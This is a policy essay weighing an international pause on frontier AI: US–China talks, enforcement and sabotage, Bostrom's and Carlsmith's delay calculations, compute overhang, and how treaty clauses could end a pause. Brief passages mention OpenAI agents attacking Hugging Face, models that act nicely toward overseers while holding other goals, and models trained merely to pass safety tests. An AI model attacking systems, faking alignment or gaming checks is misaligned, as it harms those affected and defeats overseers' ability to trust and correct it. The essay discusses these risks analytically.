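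Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI. The White House calls them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments say the talks are for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and both announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

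Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the US and China to compare how they test advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted no illusions about their differences. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends a similar agenda, starting with narrow technical problems such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unreliable code.

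The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. China's state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying, more generally, that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is close to one of Koonin's narrow agreements, but an official's account of a conversation falls far short of a verifiable treaty.

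On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He described the technology as almost completely good, with some bad parts that need to be managed carefully. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's support for international cooperation and open-source AI. Xi is more open than Trump to shared rules, but not to a pause. He has proposed an open-source AI community among the BRICS countries, and every powerful model that developers release openly makes a limit harder to enforce.

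The two countries are also still competing over chips. On 16 November the United States tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The controls could give the United States more time to respond. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the catch-up time, and halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. But Beijing also sees the controls as evidence that Washington wants to keep China behind, which makes an agreement harder to reach.

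The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and growing public concern have made an American safety law more likely. Amodei's proposals of 30 November combine such a law with support for three bills that would tighten limits on chip exports. Together, these measures might restrain American companies while making China more suspicious.

For now, the dialogue is valuable mainly because it could change beliefs. If officials on both sides saw the same test results and incident reports, a government that dismisses the risk might start to take it seriously. Without that change, the two countries have no reason to negotiate a limit. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

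### States that stay outside

Even a US–China agreement would leave other countries free to develop AI. Plan A proposes a deal among all major powers, but European governments said in September that halting AI was not an option. Most countries that refused to sign would lack the chips to train a frontier model soon, so signatories would have time to pressure them.

The mildest way to put pressure on states outside the pause is to refuse them chips. America's November rule shows how this could work. It requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. The rule serves America's competition with China rather than a treaty. Members of a pause could use the same method against outsiders, though they would have to drop the exemption. They could also reward countries that join with the chips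 and AI services they deny to others. Koonin warns that past export controls were evaded through third countries and encouraged the targets to make their own equipment. He also thinks efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded only where America and its allies kept up pressure on particular states.

If that failed, members might turn to sabotage. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* builds on a framework called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, whose name recalls the mutually assured destruction of the Cold War. Under this framework, a country won't try to dominate others with AI if it expects them to cripple the project first. The paper also describes this logic as dangerous, because a state that faces permanent domination by a rival may decide that disabling the rival's AI projects is its safest remaining choice, even if both have nuclear weapons.

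Sabotage is easiest to justify against a site that everyone agrees is training a forbidden model, but attackers will seldom have that certainty. If Koonin is right that training and weather forecasting look alike from outside, they may hit a harmless data centre. A state that is attacked may also move its chips underground or spread them out, which makes the next violation harder to find. And a cyberattack on a data centre can look like the start of a war, especially if the military also uses the site.

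The case for using force would have to be strong, because an attack could start a war. Suppose intelligence agencies are 50% sure that a site is training a forbidden model, and such a model would have a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe. Destroying the site removes at most a 5% risk of catastrophe. If the attack has more than a 5% chance of starting an equally terrible war, it makes the world less safe. That chance might be low for an attack on a small country without nuclear weapons or powerful allies. It could easily be too high for an attack on Russia, or on China if it had refused to join.

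A treaty should specify who may order each kind of pressure and what proof they need, and it should require states to demand an inspection before any attack. The new US–China incident channel could carry these demands if both governments agree. No treaty can make it safe to use force against a nuclear power, so a pause that depends on attacking one should not begin until that power has joined.

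## Weighing the harm a pause can do

War is the gravest harm that enforcing a pause could bring, but critics worry more about slower harms. A successful pause postpones whatever good advanced AI would have done and gives someone the power to prolong the delay, but a failed one may leave the most reckless developers in the lead. Stricter enforcement makes failure less likely but gives the enforcers more power, so no design can minimise both dangers.

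### What people now alive lose by waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If it kills everyone with probability x, launching it lengthens the average life when

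(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%. The result depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. Under the formula, it would then be acceptable to kill 96% of people so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would agree to that, so expected years of life can't be all that matters, even to people who ignore future generations.

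A pause concerns when to launch, so Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall over time. It starts at p₀ and safety research cuts it by a fraction g each year, while people go on dying of other causes. The delay that gives people now alive the most expected years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)], with r = −ln(1 − g).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%) and m₁ is the rate after a successful one (0.07%). If the formula gives a negative number, it is best not to wait. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, it is 9.4 years. The best delay is short when research is fast and also when it is slow, because fast research soon removes most of the risk and slow research reduces it too little to justify the deaths during the wait.

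Some of the results are sensitive to the assumptions. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% of its value each year, the best choice in Bostrom's basic model is to launch at once. If each future year is also valued 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is twice as good as well, launching at once is best again.

Bostrom recommends moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability in all areas, and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have an AGI system, because they can then test it and use it to help them. The mathematician Haggstrom calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances, a criticism that fits the rush to AGI better than the pause. But the pause may never happen, since the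 leading companies are only months apart, and Bostrom has no data on the burst of safety progress he assumes.

He is more convincing about who a delay would harm. Old and sick people may not live to see the end of a pause, and people whose lives are bad have less to lose from a gamble. A young, healthy official in a rich country can wait longer than most of the people the official decides for.

### How much AI risk must fall to justify a year's delay

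Carlsmith accepts the form of this argument but thinks Bostrom's death rate is much too high, though he hasn't fully traced why they differ. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. Bostrom's 2.5% comes from spreading an average of 40 remaining years evenly, as if a child and an 80-year-old both had a one-in-40 chance of dying this year. For a delay of a few years, the relevant number is how many people actually die, which by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day is just under 0.8% of the population a year. Carlsmith's rate of 0.75% is therefore better for short delays, but it is too low for delays of several decades, because the people now alive will grow old.

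Civilisation also runs a background risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and similar threats. Carlsmith puts it at 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century without AI. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end both risks. A year's delay then lowers the chance of reaching that future by up to 0.75 percentage points for a person now alive and by 0.1 points for civilisation. Carlsmith concludes that delay is worthwhile as long as each year cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 point, depending on whose survival counts. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for years, though perhaps not for decades.

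If a risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of delay removes two percentage points, which outweighs the harm of waiting by either measure. After ten years the risk is 7%, and another year of delay removes 0.7 points, which is about equal to the harm it does to people now alive. Measured by the survival of civilisation, waiting would still do more good than harm for almost 20 more years.

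The table applies Bostrom's formula to three rates of background loss. The last column assumes that a successful launch ends all other threats to civilisation.

| Starting risk from AI | Yearly fall in that risk | Best delay at 2.5% (Bostrom) | At 0.75% (people now alive) | At 0.1% (civilisation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | a tenth | None | None | 16 years |
| 20% | a hundredth | None | None | 79 years |
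| 20% | a tenth | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| 20% | half | 2.6 years | 4.4 years | 7.1 years |
| 50% | a tenth | 9.4 years | 20 years | 38 years |
| 50% | half | 3.9 years | 5.7 years | 8.4 years |

The answer lies between the last two columns, depending on how much value is given to future generations. Someone who gives equal weight to people now alive and to the survival of civilisation breaks even at about 0.4 points a year. In the third row, that means waiting about 16 years. The ethical disagreement matters most when the risk is low or research is slow. If the risk starts at 20% and researchers can halve it every year, people who care only about the living and people who care mainly about the future should both accept a pause of about four years.

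*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't consider future generations. Bostrom defers that analysis to later work, but in a footnote he cites his 2003 finding that very long delays can in theory be best for humanity's whole future if they lower existential risk.

The background risk could also be higher than Carlsmith assumes. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that, without AI, humanity has a more than 50% chance of extinction or severe social decline within a century, compared with about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world. Spread evenly, his 50% comes to 0.7% a year, seven times Carlsmith's figure, although it includes declines from which a civilisation could recover. Carlsmith's biggest doubt about his assumption is that AI systems already in use might make the world more dangerous during the pause, for example by helping people build biological weapons. But the first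 years after a safe superintelligence might still be dangerous, in which case waiting would add less risk than the table suggests.

These calculations all depend on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured, but they still rule out some positions. Carlsmith criticises supporters of restraint who would stop development over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast it is falling. If such a risk fell by a tenth each year, a pause would lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points in the first year, and by less each year after that. Axios reports that the AI Futures Project would delay superintelligence until 2040. That is ten years later than in its scenario without a deal. By the 0.75% measure, a delay that long is worthwhile if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, but not if it starts at 5%.

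A pause does less harm if medicine keeps improving in the meantime. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI. Waiting 50 years would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. This is a good reason to let narrow medical AI continue, even though every exception gives companies something to lobby for.

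### The power to keep everyone waiting

Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 forum debate, worried that a pause might never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) notes that some past moratoriums ended quickly, such as biologists' voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, while others became indefinite, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and several bans on genetic engineering. Barnett expects that as computing gets cheaper, an indefinite AI pause would either collapse or need increasingly harsh international pressure. He doubts that it could last without a global police state. He is much less worried about a brief pause.

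Alexander thinks it "silly to worry about world dictatorships here", because treaties usually fail by going unsigned or having no effect. He expects voters to turn against a pause once it interferes with their laptops. David Manheim, who supports a regulatory pause, adds that no treaty so far has led to global tyranny. That record is reassuring about a short pause enforced at large data centres, but less so about a long one, because no past treaty had to control a technology as it spread to ordinary computers, as Hanson fears this one would.

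A pause could also become permanent without tyranny. Alexander points out that California has nearly stopped housing construction without becoming a police state, which people a century ago would have thought impossible. Bostrom describes how officials might drift into a permanent ban by putting off each launch date, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water who wants to get in, just not yet. The people who decide are also rarely very old or very sick, so each new group may prefer to wait. Competition normally prevents such procrastination, but an international body with broad discretion has no competitors.

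A sunset clause would end the pause on a set date unless its members renewed it. This would help because those who want to extend the pause would have to win a vote, but it is weak protection if renewal becomes routine.

Carlsmith worries less about an authority's power to halt or allow AI development than about who owns the technology. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several companies compete to make them. An AI regulator could likewise judge each company's evidence of safety without owning any frontier models, so capturing it would not give anyone control of a superintelligence. A single project that did all the frontier research would be much more dangerous, because the people who decided whether it was safe to continue would also own the result.

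The two roles are hard to keep apart between rival states. Suppose an American company had to show its methods to an international regulator with Chinese staff. Washington would assume that Beijing learned everything, and Beijing would suspect the same of American staff. The two governments might then share all their research in one joint project, or one country might grow strong enough to impose the limits by force. Either outcome would concentrate power, which Carlsmith counts among his central concerns about restraint.

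Under a plain halt, nobody submits secret methods for approval, so this problem doesn't arise until someone wants permission to continue. Governments should therefore start with a simple limit and forbid the body that enforces it from training its own frontier models. Carlsmith also suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and requiring them to work openly. For example, one body could count chips, another could rule on exceptions, and a court could hear appeals. National governments often divide power in this way, but such divisions would do little to restrain a state that already had the only powerful AI.

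An exemption for national security would be a serious mistake. Bostrom warns that it would push AI work from companies to the military, where there is less public oversight and a greater risk that someone uses AI to stage a coup. Development without a pause also concentrates power, in companies or governments, and Carlsmith doesn't claim to know which course is worse. He does observe that a pause is riskier for the balance of power than for technical safety. Researchers seldom lose knowledge during a pause, but a government can easily gain power over its rivals or its citizens.

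### When development moves elsewhere

Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire. She expected companies to run illegal labs that rented computing power abroad, the least cautious researchers to leave for countries without a pause, and the governments of those countries to invest heavily while they could get ahead. In each case, the people who continued would care less about safety than those who stopped.

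There is good evidence that restrictions can drive work abroad or into hiding. The United States has tightened its export rules because Chinese companies could use advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The convention against biological weapons has no effective verification, and Carlsmith recalls that the Soviet Union, which had signed it, ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. But Manheim points to successful bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and Carlsmith expects serious domestic enforcement to deter most people. Belrose's prediction is therefore a strong objection to a pause by a few Western countries, or to one that nobody can verify. It is a much weaker objection to a verified pause that includes the United States and China, because few other countries have the chips.

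### Whether safety research needs new models

Belrose claimed that safety researchers need advanced models, partly because she found that the theories they produced before such models existed were often misleading. Daniel Filan replied in the debate that some of that early theory, including parts of Bostrom's book, had been right. Robin Hanson argues more generally that people learn to control things mostly by observing examples and trying to control them, so we would learn little about controlling powerful AI during a period when it was prevented from existing.

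This objection was stronger in 2023, when a pause would have left researchers with GPT-4 to study. Researchers now have models whose behaviour they urgently need to understand, including the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. That attack also counts against Belrose's view that alignment was going well. Her critics had warned that a model might behave nicely towards people who had power over it while having other goals. The attack doesn't prove them right, but it shows that polite answers in a chat are poor evidence of how a model behaves as an agent.

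A reader of Hanson's essay added that companies in a hurry make careless mistakes, which they could avoid by taking time to apply the safety methods they already have. A pause would help prevent these mistakes even if it produced no new insight. Hanson's point is still strong against a pause of decades, because researchers would eventually run out of useful things to learn from old models. It would also apply to a treaty that took away researchers' access to the strongest existing models. Safety researchers should keep that access during a pause, along with enough computing power to run experiments.

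### The jump when the limit is lifted

The jump in AI capability after a pause would depend on the compute overhang, the chips that developers add during the pause. Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, the compute used in the largest training runs grew nearly fourfold a year. If the supply of chips grew at that rate during a three-year pause, the first run afterwards could use about 60 times as much compute as the last one before. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, the combined effect would equal a 1,600-fold increase in compute. Developers and regulators would have had no models of intermediate strength to learn from.

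That is close to the worst case. Companies would be very unlikely to keep buying chips at the same rate for training runs they could not legally do, although they would still want many to serve customers. If a treaty also stopped the stock of chips from growing, and the pause slowed the improvement in methods to 1.5-fold a year, the jump would be a little over threefold, which is less than one year's normal growth.

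No government has paused AI and then lifted the limit, so the size of the jump is a projection. But the growth of compute and the improvement in methods are well documented, so the danger deserves to be taken seriously. The obvious remedy is to raise the limit in steps. Belrose doubted that governments would manage this, because pressure to end the pause all at once would grow as countries outside it caught up. Her doubt is reasonable for a partial pause. If all the leading countries have joined, none has to hurry to overtake an outsider, but each may still want to be first when the limit rises.

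### Giving up a lead to authoritarian states

If democracies pause and authoritarian states don't, the authoritarian states may gain a lasting military and economic advantage. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. An international agreement could have a similar effect if it gave a lagging country time to catch up or access to the leader's methods.

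There is strong evidence that America would lose its lead if it alone paused for a long time. Chinese developers are probably only six to nine months behind. They would still need chips, so the lead might last somewhat longer than that gap suggests. But Gan's model gives a further reason for caution, because in it some American limits increase the total risk if China keeps racing.

Much less is known about what the lead is worth. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that AI may never let the United States shift the balance of power dramatically, but that rivals who believe it could may take extreme preventive action against the country. A larger lead therefore doesn't automatically bring more security. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could make itself safer by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. However,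 rivals may not believe promises of restraint from a country that is racing ahead.

A government that takes both dangers seriously has to compare them. Suppose a pause cuts the risk of human extinction from an AI takeover by five percentage points but raises the chance of permanent authoritarian rule by eight. The pause is worthwhile only if such rule would be less than five-eighths as bad as extinction. People will disagree about that comparison and about both probabilities. A freeze would preserve the lead and avoid the problem, but it would also protect the profits of the leading companies and give China less reason to sign.

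### Political backlash

Bostrom lists several ways in which even asking for a pause could make a later one less likely:

- A pause comes too early, and people conclude that it was pointless.
- Governments ignore the warnings, nothing terrible happens, and the people who gave them lose credibility.
- AI companies close ranks, play down the risks and sideline their safety researchers.
- The campaign makes the technology look so important that governments compete harder for it.
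- Some campaigners turn to violence, and the debate becomes too hostile for careful laws.

Some of this loss of credibility has already happened. In 2026 The Blaze used OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 seven years earlier to dismiss Amodei's warnings. The open letter of 2023 asked for a pause that never came, and no catastrophe followed. But public concern still grew, and the Future of Life Institute's next statement drew several times as many signatures. So far, the evidence doesn't show that asking for a pause has made one less likely. Bostrom himself allows that a failed campaign may do some good, for instance by making funding for safety research look moderate by comparison.

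The effects of a pause are harder to predict because no government has imposed one. A recession could turn the public against it, and a badly written rule could create a lot of paperwork for companies without making anything safer. Supporters can reduce the danger by stating in advance what they expect a pause to achieve and by not predicting disaster on a particular date.

### Who stops, and what can go wrong

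Bostrom considers a pause by the leading company alone the least dangerous kind. It needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up, which also means it can't last long. A government moratorium can last longer, but it brings more risk of bureaucracy, military control and delay beyond what safety requires. An international ban with strict verification leaves fewer places where secret or military work could continue, but it is the most likely to become permanent because there would be nowhere left to develop AI.

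He thinks a more limited agreement is possible if American and Chinese projects are equally advanced when dangerous systems come within reach. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors might check that their biggest AI data centres were idle. This would avoid much of the harm critics expect. Inspectors would have no reason to monitor home computers, neither country would have to reveal its methods, and a short pause would leave less time for chips to accumulate. Safety researchers would need an exception for their experiments if they relied on the same data centres.

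Such an agreement would give researchers little time, so its value would depend on how well they used it. A one-year pause that began with the risk from AI at 20% would lower it by ten percentage points if researchers could halve the risk in that year, but by only two if they could cut it by a tenth.

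## Deciding when the pause ends

Negotiators have to agree on how a pause will end before anyone knows how fast safety research will go. Finke calls a condition that loosens the compute limit a relaxation condition, and one that permanently ends the agreement a termination condition. He expects the limit to rise gradually in several steps. The last increase would end the pause in practice, because the limit would then be too high to restrict anyone.

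### How earlier treaties ended

Finke examined nine treaties on weapons and the environment, and none lists criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its goal. They mostly set out what happens when a member wants to leave early.

| Treaty | Planned length | How a member could leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | About 14 years | Two years' notice, no reason needed, which ended the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice |
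| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, made permanent in 1995 | By citing extraordinary events | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed it and left in 2003. Many members don't recognise this |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | By citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | Extraordinary events, three months' notice | Nobody left, but members have accused each other of violations |
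| START, on nuclear arsenals | 15 years, extendable by five | Extraordinary events, six months' notice | The Soviet Union collapsed before the term ended, and new treaties followed |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | Twelve months' notice, and not during a war | Nobody left, but no nuclear power had joined |
| Paris Agreement | No end date | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
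| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol, on the ozone layer | No end date | One year's notice, after the first four years | Nobody left |

This gap makes sense because most of these treaties forbid things that their members never want back, such as germ weapons, so members have no reason to end a ban that works. Supporters of an AI pause usually want developers to resume one day. Their negotiators will find many precedents for leaving a treaty early but none for declaring it finished.

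A treaty with no end date may not last. Scher and colleagues give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe the limits either. Temporary measures can also become permanent. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for a three-month review and never restarted them.

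### Four standards for a relaxation condition

Finke proposes four standards for judging a relaxation condition:

- **Accuracy:** developers can meet it only if the risks really have fallen, even when someone is trying to manipulate the result.
- **Verifiability:** all members can tell whether developers have met it.
- **Sovereignty:** each state keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI.
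- **Precedent:** a similar clause has worked in an earlier treaty.

The first two often conflict. For example, anyone can check whether five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI is safe. The grades in the table are Finke's own qualitative judgments.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
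| Withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

He considers accuracy most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic gains from it. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems that afraid now, so a treaty signed soon would probably put more weight on the right to leave.

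The medium accuracy grade for an incident-free record seems too high. Finke points out that safe use of models below the limit is weak evidence about models above it, and that someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause incidents on purpose. One database he cites lists 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. The pause would probably never end if ending it required no incidents at all.

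### No end date, a fixed term and a right to withdraw

Under international law, the members of a treaty with no end date can still end it by unanimous consent, and a member can sometimes leave if circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke finds such changes hard to predict, but one he considers likely is that a country outside the treaty gets a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

Scher and colleagues gave their draft treaty an unlimited term. Members would hold a review conference every three years, but amending the treaty would require a unanimous vote of the Executive Council, which would start with the United States and China. This protects the limits against short-term pressure, but it would also let either government block any relaxation after the danger had passed. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, by contrast, predicts that a complete and permanent pause would almost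 certainly collapse within a few years or decades, and that the risk of a successful secret project would grow the longer the pause lasted.

A fixed term is easy to verify and has many precedents. But developers who expect the pause to end can spend the last year preparing for a race, so the treaty might have to restrict their preparations too. Companies would also know when to lobby governments about renewal.

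If a treaty allows withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, each government decides what is extraordinary. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, President George W. Bush cited possible missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. A government could leave an AI treaty in the same way by arguing that some outsider was catching up.

Finke would let members withdraw with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the treaty that was far behind but has now bought enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is just starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice immediately would be free to train by the time the outsider could start. With a longer notice period, the outsider could train while the member was still bound.

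Four months is shorter than the notice period in about 70% of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites. He assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent the outsider's purchase of chips, and that data centres won't get faster to build. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he wouldn't recommend a withdrawal clause.

A treaty should waive the notice period after a proven violation so that other members can restart immediately. Under Gan's equations, if a country had to wait four months before restarting, cooperation in his main example could last less than four months instead of 18.9 months.

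Scher and colleagues want leaving the agreement to be much harder. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. Other members could still attack its AI projects after it left. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. These terms would protect members from each other but wouldn't let them leave to keep ahead of an outsider. They therefore make sense only if nearly every capable country has joined or the members are prepared to stop the rest by force.

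### Judging whether AI is safe enough

Some proposals tie the end of a pause directly to safety. The statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* requires broad scientific consensus and strong public support before the prohibition is lifted. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would lift a halt once humanity has "justified confidence" that further development won't cause a catastrophe. These conditions are sensible, but a treaty would still have to name someone to decide when they have been met.

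Scher and colleagues are more specific. They suggest waiting until alignment research has a years-long record of solving problems and experts agree that its methods work. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious global AI project that outsiders can monitor. The last condition would give a lot of power to any country essential to the project, since that country could prolong the pause by refusing to join.

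The signatories could appoint a council of experts, but they would first have to agree on what question it should answer. For example, the council could judge whether the pause made human extinction within 25 years substantially less likely. Finke warns that governments might weigh the risks differently from the council or be more or less cautious, and might refuse to sign if they had to follow its verdict. He also expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts today would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

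A list of technical problems would leave the council less discretion. Finke compares this to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics and describes three kinds of results that a treaty could require:

- Researchers could extract the algorithms that a model has learned and prove that these meet safety requirements. Many developers consider this unachievable, so the condition might keep the pause in place forever.
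- Paid testers could try to make a capable model produce harmful output. In one experiment, testers spent 3,000 hours on this, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. Several people then did so within five days in a public challenge. Whether a model passes can therefore depend on who tests it.
- Researchers could explain a model's output through a complete list of the concepts it uses internally. But they have no agreed way to tell when the list is complete.

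He doesn't think any one of these results would be enough. An aligned model could still help terrorists, and a model that resists misuse could still pursue its own goals.

Preparedness also includes society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, unemployment and international crises. A treaty could require each member to publish its plans for these in a set format. Publication would be easy to verify, but a government could write an excellent plan without having the money or staff to carry it out.

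Carlsmith objects to demanding formal proof or near-total consensus, because each further year of delay also has downsides. He prefers a system that permits one level of capability at a time and keeps the next restricted. The required level of safety could also change if unapproved projects were catching up. This would make the pause more responsive to danger, but it would also give companies a reason to exaggerate how close their rivals were.

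### Finke's two-stage agreement

Since nobody can yet write a good condition for relaxing the pause, Finke would start the pause and write the condition later. During the five-year pause, the members would create an organisation to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The members would then have to agree on them. If they couldn't, they could extend the pause by two years or end it.

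He based this on the ozone treaties. Governments signed the Vienna Convention before they knew which chemicals to restrict, and agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer thinned, so he would impose the limits immediately and postpone only the decision on how to relax them.

This is the most practical of the proposals because it allows for what nobody knows yet and sets a deadline. But under Finke's wording, the agreement ends after five years unless its members agree otherwise. A government that wanted to resume could therefore reject every proposed condition and then refuse to extend the pause.

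### Pressure to end the pause and pressure to prolong it

Companies could try to influence this decision in either direction. Finke expects firms that want to resume development to work hard to meet the relaxation condition, whatever its purpose. They might train a model to pass the required tests without making it safer, or lobby for sympathetic experts on the council. Other firms may profit from the pause, for example by selling existing models that nobody is allowed to surpass. They could fund research that casts doubt on every safety result or keep asking for further studies.

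The voting rule affects whether AI companies can more easily end the pause or prolong it. Suppose the United States and China each have a 20% chance of adopting their AI companies' position, independently of each other. If the pause ends unless both governments renew it, companies that want it to end have a 36% chance of winning over at least one government, which is all they need. If the pause continues unless both agree to end it, those companies must win over both, and their chance is 4%. Under this second rule, companies that want to prolong the pause have the 36% chance, because they need only one government to refuse to end it.

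Adding members makes this worse. If ten governments all had to renew the pause, there would be an 89% chance that at least one refused. Finke suggests that, if unanimity looks too unlikely, a chosen group of signatories could decide instead. Fewer governments would then have a veto, but those in the group would attract most of the lobbying.

Requiring unanimous consent and lifting restrictions gradually protect best against resuming too early. Tests are harder to game if an independent body chooses them after the developer has submitted its model. An expiry date protects best against prolonging the pause needlessly, and publishing the reasons for each refusal would also help. An incident-free record is a poor condition for ending the pause because companies could hide incidents to end it sooner or cause them to prolong it.

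As a compromise, the pause could continue automatically for two years if the members can't agree, and then end unless they all renew it. One captured government could still delay the end by two years, but it couldn't end the pause at the first review or prolong it forever. The automatic extension is worth that possible delay because governments can end a pause later, whereas they may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous system.

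### Why permission is harder to organise than a halt

Inspectors enforcing a halt mainly have to check how much computing power developers use, but they may have to understand how a developer's model works before letting that developer resume. The developer would submit a safety case, which Scher and Thiergart define as a structured argument that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

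Within one country, a neutral agency could read a company's safety case without revealing the company's methods to competitors. But Carlsmith warns that an international agency might leak those methods to a rival state, which could use them in a secret project. A leak would also shorten how long a pause could safely last, so approving a careful project might help a reckless one. There are several ways to avoid this problem, but each has a serious drawback.

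The rivals could share all their methods openly, as Plan A proposes. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that this would help people learn which developments are frightening and stop them. But Carlsmith expects strong resistance from the leading country's security agencies.

Plan A would also let each country regulate its own companies while the others verified what they were doing, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the deal broke down, computing capacity built under it would be destroyed. A rival could control the switch for destroying it, or the data centres could be in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. This arrangement needs no global regulator, but each government would still be judging companies it wanted to succeed.

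Carlsmith also suggests more neutral evaluators or AI-assisted checks. For example, an AI system might read the safety case in a sealed data centre and report only whether it was sound. But both governments would first have to trust that system, and it would have to resist manipulation by the developer.

Testing a model discloses less about it than a full safety case would. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body could test models trained within the limits at its own facilities or at monitored data centres. Other countries might receive a summary of the results but no access to the models. The body could use these results to revise the compute limit for everyone. The first relaxation should probably be a small increase in this general limit, since that doesn't require a rival to read anyone's secret methods. But tests of smaller models can't prove that larger ones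 will be safe, so each increase would have to be modest.

Oversight would continue after a developer received permission. Scher and Thiergart note that a safety case may cover only certain uses. If it covered only AI research, the developer couldn't use the model to run a pharmaceutical company, however profitable that would be. Inspectors would have to check that the developer kept to its safety case and that nobody else was developing AI without one. Scher and Thiergart expect these checks to work if the necessary technology exists by then.

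### A review after five years

Suppose the United States, China and most other countries have paused for five years. Researchers have met three of the treaty's five technical conditions, but seven of the twelve experts on its council still oppose resuming. A country outside the treaty is building a large data centre and may soon catch up. The table compares what would happen under each rule.

| Rule for ending the pause | Result at the review |
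|---|---|
| No end date | The pause continues unless the United States and China both agree to change it |
| Fixed term | The pause ends unless the members renew it, and a single refusal is enough if renewal must be unanimous |
| Withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances | Any member may cite the outsider and leave after four months, and others may follow |
| Expert council | The pause continues, and the outsider matters only if the council's mandate includes it |
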